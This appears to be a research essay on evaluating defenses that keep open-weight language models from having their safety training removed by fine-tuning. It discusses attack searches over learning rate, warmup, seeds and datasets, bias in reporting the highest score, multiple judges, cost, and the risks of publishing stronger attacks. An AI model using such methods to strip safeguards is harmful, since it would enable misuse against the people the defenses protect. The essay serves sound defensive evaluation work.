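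Variation between random seeds makes successful attacks harder to find. An attack that works in 30% of runs will usually fail in a single run, but it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. If 5% of settings are dangerous and each works 30% of the time, a search of 40 trials with one seed per trial has a 45% chance of producing at least one success.

A useless defense can look effective if the evaluator tries fewer attack settings on the defended model than on the undefended one. With 40 random trials on the undefended model and five on the defended one, the chances of including one of the strongest 5% of settings are 87% and 23%, respectively. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the attack budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. Evaluators can compare two models in the same way, by fixing the budget and comparing the harm, or by fixing the level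 of harm and comparing the budget needed to reach it.

A search for the worst case is a poor way to learn about typical results. Bell and colleagues showed this by tuning two settings of a simple classifier of breast-cancer samples. After 23 trials aimed at the highest accuracy, good settings seemed to be confined to one small region. Another 23 trials, spread out to reduce uncertainty everywhere, showed that the region was part of a long plateau. An evaluator who wants both the worst case and the distribution of results needs some runs for each purpose.

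### Tuning the defense fairly

Testers should run a separate search over the defense's settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for Booster with 30 trials over 12 settings. Thirty random trials would have a 79% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of configurations. Testers should also run a comparable search over the undefended model's ordinary safety training, because otherwise the defense may only be beating a weak baseline.

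Developers should not tune a defense against the attacks used in its final test. At a minimum, testers should run new attack searches on the tuned model, as in TamperBench. A stricter test would hold back a whole type of attack, for example by tuning the defense against LoRA on one dataset and then testing it against full fine-tuning on harmful data from another source. TAR and PATCHER did best against attacks that resembled their training, so a final test that resembles the tuning attack will probably overstate how well a defense works. Beyer and colleagues recommend a similar separation for data, with separate, predefined sets of examples for building and testing a defense.

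### Why the highest score is too high

The highest of many noisy scores can substantially overstate the true score on average. Suppose 40 attacks all produce models with a true harmfulness of 0.50, and the evaluator tests each model on a separate random set of 100 prompts. Each measured score then has a standard error of 0.05. Some scores will be high by chance, and the highest of the 40 will average about 0.61, so an evaluator who reports the highest score will overstate harmfulness by about 0.11 on average.

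Using the same prompts for every model reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because each model still happens to do better on some prompts than on others. The bias also may not cancel when the evaluator subtracts the defended model's maximum from the undefended model's. If 20 attacks work about equally well on the undefended model and only one works on the defended model, random variation is likely to raise the undefended model's maximum more.

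Evaluators should choose the most harmful model using one set of prompts and then score it on a second set. Luck with the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is right on average for that model. They should test the saved model rather than train a new one, because an adversary would also keep the most harmful model. Retraining with new seeds instead measures how reliably the attack works.

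Fresh prompts don't correct a judge's systematic errors, so the evaluator also needs other judges and some human labels.

### Seeds, checkpoints and judges

An evaluator can run the wide search with one seed per setting, then repeat the few most harmful settings and some of those where the defense seemed to hold, since an attack that failed once may have failed by chance. Repeating every setting five times would use much of the budget on settings that don't matter. Bell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model of how noise varies across settings could help evaluators decide whether to repeat a run or try a new setting. The developer should also train the defense itself more than once.

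During each run, the evaluator saves copies of the model and measures both harm and capability. *TamperTest* found that neither changes steadily and that models sometimes recover for a while. Measuring every 100 steps can miss important early changes, since some defended models were as harmful as undefended ones after only 100 steps. Saving copies at 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024 steps takes seven measurements and covers the early part of the attack much better.

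TamperBench stores a model's responses before scoring them, so someone could apply a better judge years later. Evaluators should look for the most harmful model separately under each judge, because different judges may rate different models as worst.

### What a report could look like

The numbers below are invented. They describe a test of the claim that no attack within 1,024 steps will raise harmfulness above 0.30.

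| Measure | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability before any attack | 0.45 | 0.43 | |
| Harmless requests refused before any attack | 0.05 | 0.11 | |
| Planned attack settings | 80 | 80 | |
| Runs that crashed | 2 | 5 | |
| Runs that exceeded the capability limit | 10 | 23 | |
| Median harmfulness of the other runs, judge A | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Other runs with harmfulness above 0.30, judge A | 59 of 68 | 17 of 52 | |
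| Highest harmfulness in the search, judge A | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Same model on fresh prompts, judge A | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Worst model on fresh prompts, judge B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Worst model on fresh prompts, judge C | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Worst setting repeated, seeds above 0.30 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | |
| Highest harmfulness within 256 steps, fresh prompts, judge A | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

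The claim is false under all three judges. A paper that gave only the median could have reported a gain of 0.49, while the worst-case gain is between 0.18 and 0.32.

The last row might support a narrower claim about the defense, limited to attacks of up to 256 steps. But the evaluator noticed this limit only after seeing the results, so they should test the claim with a new search restricted to 256 steps and score the result with all three judges.

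The 23 defended runs that exceeded the capability limit may be successes for the defense, so the report has to include them. A public file could list every failed setting and why it failed.

A setting that crashes once may work on another attempt. In one of their three case studies, Linde and colleagues repeated every combination of choices ten times, and each succeeded in at least half of its attempts, including those that had failed at first. In another, which used language models to classify political texts, failures were more common for some parties than for others, so deleting them could have biased the comparison. Deleting crashed runs could likewise bias a comparison if a defended model crashed mostly at high learning rates.

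### The cost of a full test

None of the studies cited here tests every combination of attack settings, datasets and judges. TamperBench comes closest, though its main search held some choices fixed.

Expense is the most common objection to stricter standards. Bell and colleagues used 1,138 hours of GPU time for their multiverse analyses of image classifiers, which cost about $775 and emitted roughly 140 kg of carbon dioxide. At the same hourly price, the 1,200 runs in the earlier hypothetical example of a full multiverse would cost about $820 if each took an hour. Larger models and commercial prices could make the total many times higher.

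Testers can avoid some of this work. Extra judges need no new training runs, and Beyer and colleagues note that judging needs few resources. Saving copies of the model during training lets one run cover several training lengths. Separate runs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps take 1,920 steps in total, while a single run with saved copies takes 1,024, or 47% fewer.

Whether a copy saved partway through a long attack can replace a separate shorter attack depends on the learning-rate schedule. With a constant rate, a copy saved at step 256 is the same as the model from a 256-step run with the same seed and warmup. With a cosine schedule, the rate at step 256 is still high in a 1,024-step run but nearly zero in a 256-step run. The schedule made a large difference to attacks on TAR, so the evaluator should also run some shorter attacks with their own complete schedules.

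A fractional design reduces the number of runs further by testing only a balanced subset of the combinations. With eight choices that have two options each, a full crossing takes 256 runs. A well-chosen 64 are enough to estimate the effect of every choice and every pair of choices, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible. This makes a fractional design good for learning which choices matter, but it is a poor way to find the worst case. A defense might fail only under one particular combination of learning rate, warmup and dataset, and that combination could be among the 192 left out.

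If even a balanced subset is too large to test, evaluators can draw combinations at random, as Linde and colleagues mention, or estimate the untested ones with a statistical model, as Bell and colleagues did. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small set of prompts for development and keep the full set for headline claims, though they worry that researchers might accept results from the small set as sufficient.

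Cheaper testing can also waste resources. Bell and colleagues point out that researchers already use computing power on unreported trial and error, and that resources used to produce results that don't hold up are wasted. Beyer and colleagues add that when papers use small, inconsistent tests, later researchers have to rerun the old methods to make any comparison. A team with little money can make a narrower claim, which takes fewer runs to test.

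### Overfitting to a standard search

Once everyone uses the same search, developers can design defenses to pass it. TamperBench publishes its learning rates, optimizer and data sources, and a defense trained against exactly those might do well there and fail elsewhere. This could happen unintentionally if developers keep whichever version scores best.

A standard search should therefore be the minimum test. A defense that fails it needs no further testing as protection against adversaries. Any defense that passes should then face an adaptive attack, preferably run by people who did not build it. Outside testers can make mistakes, and Qi and colleagues reduced that risk by checking their reimplementations of RepNoise and TAR with the methods' developers.

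Changing the test over time would also help. Beyer and colleagues propose that benchmark makers regularly release new prompts that nobody could have trained on, perhaps every quarter. Benchmark makers could do the same with attacks by keeping some datasets and fine-tuning methods private until a developer has submitted a finished model. Scores from different rounds would be harder to compare, so each round should retest a few older defenses.

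### Publishing stronger attacks

A more thorough search for attacks will find better ways to remove safeguards, and publishing them could help the people the defense is meant to stop. This risk is more serious for open-weight models than for most software because the developer can't fix a model after releasing it.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they describe ways around safeguards but expect better evaluation to bring a net benefit. Their case is strong for the attacks they used, which changed ordinary settings such as the warmup and random seed. An adversary would probably try some of these changes anyway, and a developer who wrongly believes in a defense may release a model they would otherwise have held back.

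The argument is weaker for an attack that takes unusual expertise to find and that restores dangerous knowledge in a model that is already public. The evaluator could then publish the harmfulness scores and the general type of attack, and give the exact settings only to the developer and other testers who need to check the result. Evaluators rarely need to publish the attacked model or the harmful training data. Testing before release avoids much of the dilemma, because the developer can still fix the defense or decide not to publish the weights.
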